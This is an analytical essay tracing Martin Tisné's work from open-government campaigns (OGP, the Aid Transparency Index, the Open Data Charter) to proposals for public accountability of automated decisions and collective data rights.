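# Martin Tisné: from open government to public accountability for AI

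## 2008–2016: Making governments publish what they do

Martin Tisné is a campaigner and funder who helped found the Open Government Partnership (OGP), Publish What You Fund and the Open Data Charter, which press governments to publish what they do. He has since moved to AI, most recently with Current AI, which backs AI built for public needs. His career bears on what people who want to hold AI companies to account can learn from a campaign to open governments.

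Transparency is the release of information about an institution or system to people outside it. Accountability is the duty of those with power to justify their decisions and face consequences for them. A ministry that posts its budget online is transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody can make it explain an overspend and face consequences for it. Open government combines transparency and accountability. Governments should publish what they do, let citizens take part and answer for the results. Open data is data that anyone may freely access, use and share, usually in machine-readable form. Natalia Carfi, who directs the Open Data Charter, said in the CIVICUS interview *Data belongs to the public; the state simply generates and manages it* that a PDF full of tables may be transparent but is not open, because nobody can cross-reference it with other databases.

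Biographies differ on how large a role Tisné played in founding the Open Government Partnership (OGP). According to OGP's own biography, *Martin Tisné*, he incubated the partnership as director of the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, a group of donors that fund open-government work. He helped found OGP in 2010 and 2011, then sat on its Steering Committee as a civil society member from 2011 to 2016. A biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy centre, also titled *Martin Tisné*, says he founded OGP "alongside the Obama White House". OGP's more modest wording is probably safer. The Silicon Flatirons biography also says he co-founded Publish What You Fund and initiated the Open Data Charter. By 2013 he was director of policy at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor.

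### A low bar to entry

A government that wants to join the Open Government Partnership (OGP) must first score at least 75%, or 12 points of 16, on an eligibility test. OGP's staff use outside data to score each country out of four on budget transparency, access to information, disclosure of officials' assets and civil liberties, according to OGP's *Eligibility Criteria & OGP Values Check Assessment* (2025). Publishing the budget proposal on time earns two points, and publishing the audit report earns another two. An access-to-information law earns four, a constitutional guarantee three and a draft law one. A law that makes officials declare their assets earns four if the public can see the declarations and two if not. Points for civil liberties are based on a sub-score in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. A government with full marks in the other three areas can pass with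 no points for civil liberties. Since September 2017, countries seeking to join have also had to pass a Values Check on how far the state controls or represses civil society groups. Existing members are exempt. A country that passes picks a lead ministry, and a minister sends a letter endorsing OGP's founding declaration.

OGP deliberately sets a low bar for entry. In June 2013, when advocates were arguing over whether Russia and South Africa belonged in it, Tisné wrote in *OGP Rules of the Game* (2013) that they were making a tactical mistake. He argued that OGP let countries in easily and then tried to start a "race to the top", with rewards for excellence and penalties for backsliding or inaction, rather than being a "good performers' club". On that view, the promises a government makes after joining matter more than which governments join.

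Those promises go into a national action plan, which officials and civil society groups write together. Tisné called this participation the defining feature of OGP and complained that the guidance on it was weak, consisting of five steps that all dealt with consultation on a country's first draft. He wanted every plan to "stretch" a government past what it was already doing. He also wanted a relevance check, because nothing stopped a government from filing a plan about cleaner beaches or faster marriages for pregnant women. Until February 2026, a plan ran for a fixed two or four years. Governments may now submit commitments singly or in batches, each lasting one to six years, according to OGP's *FAQs on the Action Framework Review* (2026).

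OGP's Independent Reporting Mechanism publishes one report on the design of a plan and another on its results. In the year to March 2026 it issued 10 design reports and 24 results reports, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Accountability Report 2025/26* (2026). It has paused design reviews for plans that arrived after the rule change while it works out a new method. Tisné wrote in 2013 that however well the reviewers do their job, their work "will always be post-hoc", because they arrive once the plan exists.

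When a government fails to meet OGP's requirements, OGP sends it a letter and publishes the letter. Under the rules the Open Government Partnership (2025) applied until February 2026, failures in two consecutive plan cycles put a country under review, and three years without a plan led to a recommendation that OGP declare it inactive. OGP has sent many of these letters, including to rich democracies such as the United States, Norway, Sweden and Denmark, which all received one in 2023. Under the new rules, a government that goes more than a year without a live commitment gets a warning, then faces a public watch list, inactive status and finally removal. One that seriously breaches the standards for working with civil society faces review, then probation, then removal. Members that are inactive or on probation cannot vote, hold office in OGP or win its awards. Every member started with a clean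 record under the new rules, so the earliest possible warning for inactivity is 4 February 2027.

The harshest of these penalties is removal from OGP, which governments join voluntarily. Nobody can fine a government for breaking an OGP commitment or order it to compensate a citizen, so OGP provides only a weak form of what the political scientist Jonathan Fox calls hard accountability. Fox uses the term for accountability that includes sanctions or remedies as well as answers.

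By 2014 Tisné seems to have been less sure that a low bar was enough. In a post for the Open Government Partnership, *Testing the boundaries of OGP*, he asked whether governments are more likely to reform before or after they join an international initiative. He drew a comparison with the European Union, which countries worked hard to qualify for in the early 2000s. Once they were members, the EU struggled to sustain the same ambition, even with many incentives to offer. He also reported a worry within civil society that governments would use OGP to "open wash", much as polluters greenwash. He thought a draft policy on members that violated human rights on a large scale would be a significant test, and he suggested tightening the civil liberties criterion and creating an independent ranking of members.

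The point about the criterion is in some tension with his complaint a year earlier about advocates' fixation on eligibility. Others in civil society wanted to go further. In an April 2016 open letter published by Access Info (2016), a group of organisations argued that OGP could not be credible without strong core criteria for every participating country.

### Kept promises and modest ones

Tisné's early assessment of the results was enthusiastic. Reviewers gave a star to commitments that were relevant to open government, had significant social impact and were substantially or fully complete. Within three years of OGP's launch, Tisné reported in *The Ambition of Open Government Partnership* that 194 of 783 commitments from 35 countries had earned one, or 24.7%. From a funder's perspective, he wrote, that made OGP "one of the best returns on investment we've had". He was a funder and a member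 of the Steering Committee at the time, so he was not a neutral judge. About three in four commitments failed at least one of the tests, and the figure does not show how many of the 194 reforms governments would have made anyway.

Quite a few of the commitments governments made through the Open Government Partnership (OGP) seem to have added little to what they were already doing or planning. Corruption Watch recounts in *OGP for transparency, accountability and sustainability* that reviewers in 2013 found a number of South Africa's commitments did not go beyond its practice before it joined. A decade later, the United States drew a similar criticism. Schuman (2025) wrote in *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report* that the government had met many of its objectives, but that these were largely tasks it had already set for itself. The next administration then rolled back what it had achieved.

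A high completion rate therefore doesn't show that a plan was ambitious. By the Open Government Partnership's (OGP) count, Canada completed or made good progress on 98 of the 106 activities in its 2022–2024 plan, but that count doesn't measure how hard the activities were. *OGP Vital Signs* (2021), a study by OGP's staff covering ten years of data, found no clear link between completion and ambition. By then OGP had 78 member countries and more than 4,500 commitments.

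*OGP Works*, the Open Government Partnership's summary of that research, reports that ambition is the strongest predictor of early results, meaning concrete changes in what a government does. Ambition was generally not improving. The summary also reports that involving civil society throughout predicts more ambitious commitments and better implementation, even after controlling for other factors. Yet fewer than half of governments explained how they had used the public's suggestions. Implementation rates also differed by nearly 35% between the richest and poorest members. Analysts at the Center for American Progress looked at ambition and an outside ranking of budget openness, and described progress as "a crawl—not a race—to the top".

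The evidence is mixed on Tisné's question of before or after. Members improved more than non-members on fiscal transparency, but OGP's staff found no relationship between OGP outcomes and improvements in open contracting, and members' civil liberties kept declining. Countries also choose to join, so a gap between members and non-members may exist because the governments that joined were already inclined to reform. *Learning to Open Government* (2017), a study of OGP in practice, concluded that OGP had as yet "little purchase" on the conditions that reform depends on.

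Azerbaijan is the clearest case of public findings that changed nothing. In March 2015 Publish What You Pay, CIVICUS and Article 19 complained that the government was making it difficult for civil society to operate. OGP investigated under its new response policy, which Tisné had called a test, and found the concerns valid. In May 2016 the Steering Committee voted to make Azerbaijan inactive, by 16 to 3 with 3 abstentions according to Armenpress, and gave the government up to a year to respond. In June 2017 the Open Government Partnership (2017) kept the country inactive because the constraints on non-governmental organisations remained. OGP had done more or less what its rules allowed, but the government evidently preferred keeping its restrictions to remaining a member. OGP's public file on Azerbaijan ends with the country's withdrawal in July 2023. Hungary resigned in December 2016, when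 OGP was probably about to declare it inactive for missed deadlines, according to *Seven Nations to Join OGP; Hungary Quits Under Duress* (2016).

### Ranking the donors

Tisné's model for an OGP ranking was the Aid Transparency Index, which Publish What You Fund has run since 2011. The index depends on a common publishing standard, the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) Standard, and gives donors a reason to use it. Donors that follow the standard release their budgets, projects and spending in one format, so a finance ministry in a recipient country can add up what several donors are spending there without reconciling separate reports.

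Publish What You Fund gives each donor a score out of 100, weighting the quality and frequency of the data it publishes in the IATI format along with the results of a manual survey, according to the *2026 Aid Transparency Index technical paper* (2026). Before the latest edition, it ranked 50 large agencies, which accounted for 92% of all spending published under the IATI standard, its chief executive wrote in Devex's *The 2026 Aid Transparency Index is canceled. Here's what it means*.

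Donors' scores ran from 0% to 78% in 2011 and from 0% to 91% in 2012, according to Publish What You Fund's *2012 Aid Transparency Index* (2012). The scoring method has changed since, so those percentages are hard to compare with today's. The 2024 scores were nonetheless the highest the group had recorded. Publish What You Fund (2025) then announced that it could not find the $300,000 it needed for the next edition. It relaunched the index in 2026 by charging organisations for accreditation, which includes a practice round with detailed feedback. The major donor governments from the 2024 edition stayed in the ranking whether they paid or not, so they could not avoid being ranked by refusing to pay, but some entrants got practice and feedback that others did not.

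Forster (2026) reports in *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise* that Germany's main aid bodies fell from 75.2 to 59.7 in the 2026 index, and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office from 82.9 to 69.0. The US State Department fell from 48.6 to 42.6, 23.5 points below the 2024 score of USAID, which used to handle most American aid. These three countries gave over 40% of official aid in 2025, and their falls suggest that transparency can decline quickly when leaders stop caring about it. Even so, 20 of the 33 organisations rated "good" or "very good", and Spain's aid agency gained 57.7 points, the largest rise in the index's history. Forster, who runs Publish What You Fund, reads Spain's gain as proof that transparency can recover quickly when leaders care about it.

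The information that the three largest donors held back is mostly forward-looking budgets, strategies and objectives. Outsiders can still see much of these donors' past spending, but a recipient government needs to know what they intend to spend in order to plan next year's clinics.

The two organisations' work overlapped in the UK, where aid transparency was one of the government's OGP commitments. The government's *UK NAP6 final status update commitment 2* marks as "Completed" milestones such as taking part in a review of IATI's strategy and sharing good practice with other donors. Officials could complete both while the Foreign Office published less about its own plans. Counting activities will give a different assessment of the same department than an index that scores its data, and the index better reflects what an outsider can use.

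### The Open Data Charter and the "data revolution"

The 2015 Open Data Charter requires less of governments than OGP does. Under its six principles, data should be open by default, timely and comprehensive, accessible and usable, and comparable and interoperable; governments should release it to improve governance and citizen engagement, and to support inclusive development and innovation. A national or local government adopts the Charter by publicly endorsing these principles, then puts them into its own policies. The Charter has no points test and no equivalent of OGP's reviewers, so a government can still engage in what Carfi, too, calls open washing, which means publishing data nobody cares about in order to claim an open data policy.

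Carfi's best example of success comes from Chile, where the Charter's staff worked with the environment ministry on opening its data. They later learned that a new environmental transparency law required open formats, and that people involved in drafting it credited the joint work. Openness therefore changed a decision, although the decision was itself about publishing, and the evidence is Carfi's account of what the drafters thought. She also says that nobody had campaigned for the clause, which came out of day-to-day work with officials who put the idea into the law themselves.

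Tisné made his fullest case for open data in October 2015, a month after the United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals amid much talk of a "data revolution". In *The revolution will be open* (2015), he objected that people were discussing how statistics help officials make decisions but hardly discussing why the public should have them. He argued that journalists and civil society groups need the data to check whether governments are keeping their promises, starting with those about money. He also argued that publishing data improves it. Officials had often told him that they could not release figures because the figures might be wrong, and he thought this was a very good reason to release them, since outsiders would find the errors. He also wanted people who use public services to have a say in policy, and official auditors to take account of citizens' audits.

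Tisné conceded that more and better data alone had not changed the course of history, and put his hopes in people who "access it, mobilize, and press for change". Azerbaijan shows how much depends on people being able to press for change, because the government was restricting the groups that might have done so.

Tisné also wrote in the essay that, besides statistics, governments should open up "the formula, the algorithms, the models underpinning decision making" so that outsiders could check and improve them. His example was the climate models that countries were using to prepare for that year's Paris talks.

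## 2017–2018: From government data to automated decisions

A year after he asked governments to open up their algorithms and models, Tisné argued in *From Tech-Driven to Human-Centred* that publishing data had not worked as its advocates expected. The essay is now on the website of Luminate, the foundation that grew out of his team at Omidyar Network. It is undated, but Tisné probably published it in November 2016. Luminate's *News & insights* page lists it beside a post about "next week's" Open Up, a conference that Omidyar Network held on 15 November that year, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Omidyar Network: Open Up 2016*.

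The British minister Francis Maude had predicted that armies of "armchair auditors" would comb through government data. Tisné wrote that they never appeared, and that non-governmental organisations did the work instead. By 2010 an international research project had tracked 63 uses of technology for transparency. Tisné thought the ones with the most impact came from professional organisations that turned data into information people could act on. He was a funder and doesn't explain how he measured impact, so his judgement is more an impression than a finding.

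He therefore wanted governments to fit their releases to what these organisations needed. His model was OpenCorporates, a company database that works with the anti-corruption group Global Witness to learn what its investigators are looking for. Tisné expected many in the movement to object that only users know what they need, and that governments can reach them only by releasing everything. He replied that data "hasn't magically found its users". Reformers had used a lot of political capital to release sensitive information such as contracts, and he worried that people might dismiss the whole movement as a fad if services and government did not improve.

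He doesn't discuss how this conflicts with the Open Data Charter's principle of openness by default. Tailoring releases also requires someone to decide whose needs count, and officials who make that choice can pick the data least likely to embarrass them.

### Bus timetables and budgets

According to Yu and Robinson's *The New Ambiguity of "Open Government"* (2012), officials were already choosing harmless data to publish. Budapest and Szeged published machine-readable transit timetables, which let Google Maps plan journeys, while Hungary's government was becoming less accountable. "Open government" had once meant access to information that officials might prefer to keep secret, as in the campaign for the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966. "Open data" came from science, where NASA used the phrase in agreements about satellite data in the 1970s. Yu and Robinson argued that the Obama administration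 had merged the two ideas. Its directive required each agency to publish at least three "high-value" datasets, and a dataset could qualify by creating economic opportunity. Many agencies published data that was already online elsewhere.

Yu and Robinson found the same ambiguity in OGP, whose declaration promises better services and innovation as well as accountability. They quoted Nathaniel Heller, who had helped create OGP, on Kenya's new data portal. Heller feared that open data gave governments an easy way to avoid harder reforms, such as disclosing who finances political parties. Yu and Robinson proposed asking two separate questions about any release: how easily others can reuse the data, and whether it mainly improves services or accountability. They granted that the ambiguity could sometimes be useful, since a government that puts contracts online to help businesses may also make corruption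 easier to spot.

Tiago Peixoto, a scholar of digital government, thought this didn't go far enough, because even politically important data may lead to nothing. Peixoto (2013), in *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability*, set out four steps:

1. The government discloses information.
2. The information reaches the people it is meant for.
3. Those people can make sense of it and react.
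4. Officials respond, or the public sanctions them through institutions.

Disclosure is at most a quarter of the process. The rest depends on what Peixoto called publicity and political agency. Publicity usually requires skilled intermediaries and a free press, and political agency requires elections and other ways to reward or punish officials. He then checked countries that had recently launched open data portals. The press was only partly free or not free in 43% of them, and 30% were not rated fully free for civil liberties and political rights. He thought portals in these countries could still be useful, since reformers inside a repressive government might use one to push for more.

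Tisné's essay does not mention this exchange, but his NGOs are the intermediaries Peixoto had in mind. The essay has much less on the fourth step. The issue came up at Open Up, where protecting civic space was an overarching concern, according to Luminate's *Why 2017 must be the year that open government demonstrates transformative impact*.

More than a decade later, Peixoto (2026) tested whether AI could take over the intermediaries' job. In principle, anyone can now ask in plain language how much a government gave its ombudsman and how much the ombudsman spent. In *Openwashing by Architecture*, he describes building a tool to query the budget data of a Latin American country he calls Apertura, and using it to examine one oversight institution. The tool produced clean charts, but for the latest year it reported total appropriations at about a fifth of the figure he could reconstruct from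 parliamentary testimony, press reports and audit documents. Nothing in the data indicated that the tool's figure was partial. The finance ministry published fuller figures, but in dashboards that a person has to click through and read.

Peixoto concluded that AI had eased the second and third steps, but that governments had never properly completed the first and the fourth remained as hard as ever. He wants portals to state what share of the records each release covers, and he wants rules that make published figures auditable against a government's internal accounts. His test covers one institution in a country he doesn't name, so others can't easily repeat it. It still exposes a weakness in Tisné's 2015 argument that governments should release doubtful figures because outsiders would find the errors. Peixoto argues that hardly anyone had the skills to look, so governments faced no consequences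 for publishing only a fraction of their records.

### The end of the "evangelical phase"

The rest of Tisné's 2016 essay concerns the harm that data can do. He wrote that the "evangelical phase" of the open data movement was ending. Campaigners no longer had to preach openness to get a hearing, and could debate whether, when and how to share data or keep it closed, given the effects on privacy, surveillance and discrimination. He also criticised his own side, the open government movement, for relying too much on technology in decision-making and questioning it too little.

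Tisné says his team at Omidyar Network began funding open data in 2012 and added privacy and surveillance reform after Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance in 2013. He says the team then re-examined data releases because governments and companies were using more data and computing power to automate decisions. These are decisions about people made wholly or partly by software, such as which immigrants to screen or who gets a social service. The agenda for Open Up included a session on automated decisions in government, according to Luminate's *What will open government look like in 2025*.

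In January 2017 the Knight Foundation announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, a $27 million pool for research on AI in the public interest. Omidyar Network, where Tisné led policy and related investments for the governance team, gave $10 million. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also gave $10 million, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each.

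### Looking at more than the code

Tisné's team also worked with Upturn, a Washington group concerned with technology and justice, on a 2018 study of how outsiders can examine automated decisions. For *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, Rieke, Bogen and Robinson reviewed the research literature, held dozens of interviews with campaigners, regulators, technologists and companies, and collected real attempts to investigate a system. Robinson is the same David Robinson who had written about bus timetables. Tisné wrote the foreword and is listed as a contributor, and Omidyar Network also funded Upturn, as Ahmed explains in *Why we invested*. Because of these ties, the study is a good guide to the direction of his thinking but not an independent check on it.

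Its main finding is that scrutiny can begin without source code. Rieke and colleagues argued that a system's purpose and the policies around it matter as much as its technical details, and often more. Lenders' credit scores, for example, predict whether somebody will default on a debt. When American employers began using the scores to judge job applicants, campaigners could object, without seeing the code, that the scores were never meant to measure character. Policies matter because people act on what the software produces. A police department's program may give an address a colour-coded threat score, but the effect on whoever lives there depends on what the department tells officers to do when the score is red.

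The study describes six ways to investigate a system. Journalists can interview insiders and find documents. Researchers can watch people at work with the software. The sociologist Angèle Christin did this in newsrooms and courts, and found professionals ignoring or criticising the software's recommendations. Lawyers can demand records. Outsiders can test a system as a "black box" by changing the inputs and recording the outputs. The Consumer Federation of America asked car insurers for quotes using one customer profile, changed only the marital status, and found that insurers quoted higher prices to single, separated, widowed and divorced people than to married people.

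The remaining two methods are to examine the data a system learned from and to read its code. Reading the code settled the Volkswagen emissions case because investigators had a precise question and a legal limit to check against, and they found the section that cheated the test. Code was much less useful when CivicScape, a predictive policing company, released its model. Critics said they could not properly evaluate it without the police data, and the code could not show how officers responded to its predictions. So Tisné's 2015 request that governments open up "the algorithms, the models" would have provided only part of what people needed to evaluate such systems.

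In two of the cases, people could learn something about a system without seeing its code. In 2015 a civil society group in Poland examined how labour offices profiled unemployed people. It read the questions that the offices asked, then collected statistics on who was assigned each profile and which employment programmes each profile received. The offices were more likely to class women, older people and those with less education as "far" from the labour market, which gave them lower priority for help. The group had also asked whether the profiles predicted anyone's chances of finding work, but these figures don't measure that.

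In 2017 the *New York Times* exposed Greyball, a tool that the ride-hailing company Uber used to evade regulators. The software identified likely officials using their credit card details, where they opened the app and other clues, then showed them a different version of the app. Current and former employees told reporters about the tool and gave them documents. The US Department of Justice then opened a criminal investigation. Outsiders could not easily have tested for this behaviour without already knowing about Greyball, because Uber had built it to deceive the people most likely to check.

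Rieke and colleagues concluded that scrutiny doesn't have to be sophisticated to succeed. Their evidence probably overstates slightly how well simple methods work, because they took many of their cases from investigations that had already attracted notice. Finding out that a system exists is still hard. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025), based on three years of investigations into public-sector systems, lists secrecy about how these systems are used and the difficulty of reaching affected people among the main obstacles.

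### Vendors and trade secrets

Freedom-of-information laws generally give people a right to records held by public bodies, but not to those held by companies such as Uber. Requests to public bodies have had mixed results. A California trucking company asked the Federal Highway Administration for the source code behind its safety ratings. The agency refused, arguing that the code concerned internal practice and that disclosure would help companies get around the rules, but in 1992 a judge ordered it to hand over the code. Students at the University of Maryland later asked all 50 US states about algorithms in criminal justice. Most refused, and one supplied the code of a program that predicts reoffending. Defence lawyers who seek such code in court also often fail, because judges accept that it is a trade secret.

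The law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba wrote that governments often buy AI tools from private vendors, which makes it even harder to know what a government is doing when it uses them. In *Transparency's AI Problem* (2021), she argued that automated government amplifies existing weaknesses in freedom-of-information law, including privatisation, secrecy and a habit of disclosing only in response to requests. That habit is especially unhelpful here because people can't request records about a system they have never heard of. She wanted new forms of oversight that are independent of vendors and represent the people the decisions affect.

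Her objection weakens the case for applying open-government methods to companies, but regulators have powers that campaigners lack. The US Federal Trade Commission used its antitrust powers to demand internal documents about how Google ranked its own products. It found evidence of misbehaviour but chose not to act, whereas the European Commission investigated similar conduct and fined Google $2.7 billion.

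Legislators can also make companies publish information. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, California now requires generative AI developers to disclose information about their training data, and Elon Musk's xAI has sued to block the law on constitutional grounds. The institute is defending the law in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, treat California as an early test of whether such rules violate free speech, an objection that a public agency can't ordinarily raise against a records request.

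Even a disclosure law that survives may do little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites an argument by Guha and colleagues that disclosure rules can be easy to adopt without giving consumers protection they can act on. Corporate financial reporting offers a more hopeful precedent. Harvard's Ash Center points out that the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise financial reports or cover banks and railroads, and that disclosure rules can take decades to produce safer products and services. That is a long wait for someone who has just been refused a benefit by an automated system.

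### What officials took from open data

Officials who had worked on open data tried to apply its lessons to the algorithms that governments use. In *Open Algorithms: Lessons Learned from the Open Data Movement*, a 2021 paper from the UK Cabinet Office and the French data agency Etalab, Domagala, Pénicaud and Chignard used practitioners' experience in both fields to recommend ways to make algorithms more transparent. One lesson from an exchange among officials from France, the Netherlands and New Zealand was that dumping data on a portal isn't enough, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Open Algorithms: Experiences from France, the Netherlands and New Zealand*.

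France had the most ambitious law. It requires public agencies to list their main decision-making algorithms and publish the rules these follow. Agencies have struggled to comply, partly because nobody had told them how to take an inventory or what to include, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers* (2021). Etalab set up a working group of public servants in 2020 to help. It advised officials to ask an agency what decisions it makes every day and then check whether software plays a part, rather than start with the word "algorithm", which is hard to define. Lyon began with its social affairs departments because they make daily decisions about vulnerable people, the Open Government Partnership reports.

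The Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector* reports that a growing number of OGP members now include policies on public-sector technology in their action plans. These commitments are voluntary, which is OGP's usual weakness. A register also relies on the agency under scrutiny to describe itself, and it doesn't give affected people the kind of seat Bloch-Wehba wanted. But starting from decisions avoids part of the vendor problem. A welfare office knows whether it uses a purchased program to rank applicants, and it can publish that fact, the program's purpose and the instructions to staff without seeing the vendor's code.

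## 2019–2021: A proposed law for harms that fall on groups

A public register of algorithms mainly helps people who already suspect that software played a part in a decision about them. Tisné came to think that much of the harm from automation reaches people who have no such suspicion, often through data about somebody else. In *It's time for a bill of data rights* (2018), he argued that data ownership wouldn't protect people, because an organisation can still draw conclusions about them from statistics about others. He wanted people to have a say in how organisations use their data without having to own it.

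He went further in *The Data Delusion* (2020), an essay he wrote while at Luminate. It proposes a law against collective harm, which is harm people suffer because of data about others or because of the group an algorithm puts them in. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, edited the essay at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center.

### Other people's data

Tisné compared data with carbon dioxide. He wrote that a neighbour's car and a factory on another continent affect him more than his own emissions do, and that people are likewise "more impacted by other people's data than by data about them". Refusing to join Facebook gives a person little protection if everyone around them has joined, because the company can learn about them from the others. Individual consent is therefore a weak safeguard, since people who agree to share their data also expose others who had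 no say.

The comparison between data and carbon dioxide is less helpful as a guide to regulation. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, so governments can count tonnes and cap them. Data has no comparable unit, and its harms fall much more heavily on some groups than on others. Tisné mostly used the comparison to make a point about legal proof. Data protection law builds any claim around the person who was harmed. He thought this was like requiring a case about a whole country's emissions to prove what they had done to one person.

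Such a person can rarely show a court much individual harm. By Tisné's figures, Facebook earned about $10 from each daily user in 2018, while its net income was $22 billion. Tisné also described the case of David Carroll, an American professor who used British data protection law to seek his records from Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a 2018 scandal over Facebook data. Carroll hoped his file would show what the company had done to democracy. He challenged the company's liquidation on public interest grounds and lost, because the judge considered only his interests as a creditor.

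Tisné thought law and business had moved in opposite directions. After the Second World War, human rights law focused on protecting groups, notably by making genocide a crime. As computing spread in the 1970s, lawmakers turned to individual privacy and consent, an approach that eventually shaped the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2018. Technology companies, meanwhile, went from analysing individuals to analysing groups.

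He distinguished three kinds of harm:

- An individual harm comes from data about the person who suffers it, as when an employer rejects an applicant because of their age.
- An inferred harm comes from data about other people. Researchers took photos from an American dating site and used them to develop software that guesses people's sexuality from their faces. The people in the photos may suffer nothing, while someone who never used the site may be labelled gay, rightly or wrongly.
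- An optimised harm comes from the goal a company sets for its software. Tisné's example is YouTube, whose recommendations he said drew viewers towards ever more extreme videos. That could take a jogger to ultramarathons, but it could also take someone from political rallies to conspiracy theories, and the effects reach people who never use YouTube.

Tisné argued that the law deals reasonably well with individual harms but badly with the other two, partly because victims can't see them. People harmed by an algorithm often don't know that it put them in a group, or which one. His evidence for the YouTube example is a newspaper column by the academic Zeynep Tufekci, so the example is best treated as an illustration.

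### Answers and consequences

Tisné drew on research on open government to decide what the law should require. He cited Jonathan Fox's *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007) for the claim that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for accountability. Fox and David Robinson, of the Upturn study, both commented on a draft of the essay.

Fox distinguished two kinds of transparency. Opaque transparency releases information that doesn't reveal how an institution behaves, or that proves unreliable. Clear transparency gives outsiders reliable information about what an institution does, who is responsible and where the money goes. He also contrasted hard accountability with a soft kind, in which officials must answer for their decisions but face no sanctions.

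Fox's example is American farm subsidies. The data was nominally public, but a watchdog had to invest heavily before anyone could use it. The watchdog's work received a lot of press coverage, but payments to large agribusinesses still went up. Fox wrote, "Transparency mobilises the power of shame, yet the shameless may not be vulnerable." That also fairly describes what happened when OGP criticised Azerbaijan.

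Tisné built his proposal around three elements that he thought hard accountability requires:

1. The public can find out where and when organisations use automated decisions, and how these affect people and groups.
2. The public has a right to meaningful input and can call on those in authority to justify their decisions.
3. Somebody can enforce sanctions.

He called the first element "clear transparency", which is Fox's term. The second includes Fox's soft accountability, and the third turns that into hard accountability. The third element is what OGP most obviously lacked, but Tisné doesn't present any of this as a lesson from OGP, which the essay mentions only in his biography.

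### The public interest data bill

Tisné's bill is a one-page outline and not a legal text. It would apply to both companies and governments, and its main provisions are:

- They must open up the data and source code behind high-risk algorithms.
- They must publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of whom an automated system may affect and how, before they use a high-risk system. They must also repeat it on a regular schedule.
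- The rules cover partly automated decisions, data that isn't personal, and small changes to an algorithm that add up to a large effect on a group.
- The public gets real influence over the use of automated decisions, beyond being consulted.
- Both individuals and organisations can request information, including the factors an algorithm applied to a person or group and how much weight each one had.
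- Regulators can impose sanctions and have the money to do their work. These include the bodies that enforce labour, discrimination and environmental law.

The money matters because, as Tisné noted, regulators could already fine companies up to 4% of their turnover under the GDPR but had rarely done so. Half of Europe's data protection regulators had five or fewer technical experts. He found similar gaps in the US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 proposal that stalled in Congress. It relied on a regulator with fairly weak powers, gave the public no meaningful input and didn't clearly require companies to publish their assessments.

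His own outline has gaps too. It sets no fines and doesn't say what happens when a company claims that its code is a trade secret. It defines "high-risk" by evidence that an algorithm affects some groups worse than others. This is somewhat circular, because outsiders may need the data to produce that evidence. The outline also puts source code first, although the Upturn study he had introduced two years earlier found that scrutiny could often begin without it.

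In a May 2021 article for *MIT Technology Review*, *Collective data rights can stop big tech from obliterating privacy*, Tisné recommended wider use of class actions, in which many people sue together, because these suits can force a company to change even when each person has lost very little. The European Parliament had passed a measure in November 2020 requiring all 27 member states to allow them. He also recommended building on France's Digital Republic Law of 2016.

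### A rejected university applicant

One of Tisné's examples shows how the GDPR, the French law and his bill differ. Suppose a public university ranks applicants with an algorithm that considers their grades and where they live, and an admissions officer approves the list. An applicant from a poor suburb doesn't get a place.

Under the GDPR, she can ask how her personal data is used. But Tisné pointed out that its rules on automated decisions cover only significant decisions that use personal data and involve no human. A university place is clearly significant, but the university could argue that the rules don't apply because the officer signed the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed this gap. It ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and in 2025 that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how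 such a system used their data. She would probably learn more today than in 2020, though mostly about her own case. A student group that suspected bias against the whole suburb would have more trouble. The GDPR lets countries allow organisations to complain without a mandate from a particular person, but only three of 28 had done so when Tisné wrote.

France's law covers decisions by public bodies even when software makes only part of the decision. According to Tisné, the applicant could find out how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used and whether her grades counted for more than her address. An advocacy group could request the source code without first finding someone who can prove harm, whom he called a "perfect plaintiff" in the 2021 article.

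University admissions are an awkward example, however, because France has a special rule that lets only applicants ask how a university assessed them. The student union UNEF challenged the rule, and in April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld it but said that universities must publish their criteria after each admissions round, including how far they used an algorithm. Tisné doesn't mention this. French officials have also resisted requests in other fields. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023) reports that the finance ministry refused to answer requests about its housing tax algorithm.

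Under Tisné's bill, the university would have to assess the algorithm's effect on groups such as applicants from poor suburbs, publish the results and give the public real influence before using it. The student group could then ask how the algorithm had weighted addresses, and a regulator could punish the university for refusing to answer. But the outline doesn't require anyone to reconsider the applicant's case. The GDPR would help her more with that because, where it applies, she can challenge the decision and ask for a human to review it.

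### Whose public interest?

Some critics accepted Tisné's diagnosis but doubted that governments would use such a law well. Valente and Brito Cruz, responding in 2021 for the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, pointed out that Brazil already protects "collective and diffuse interests" in environmental and consumer cases. They quoted the researcher Rafael Zanatta, who thinks Brazil is ahead of Europe on collective protection and behind it on personal data. They worried that the phrase "public interest", which could refer to democracy, equality or dignity, is so vague that it gives officials a lot of discretion, especially where business interests can capture the government.

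Luminate largely conceded the point after interviewing digital rights experts in Latin America. Tisné's account of the law moving from groups to individuals in the 1970s didn't fit the region, where military dictatorships ruled at the time. Javier Pallero of the campaign group Access Now said the dictatorships left behind an idea of the state as all-powerful, so collective rights over data can come to mean state control of data. Luminate suggested looking for solutions that depend less on the state, such as communities managing their own data, or Colombia's constitutional rule that certain groups must be consulted in advance.

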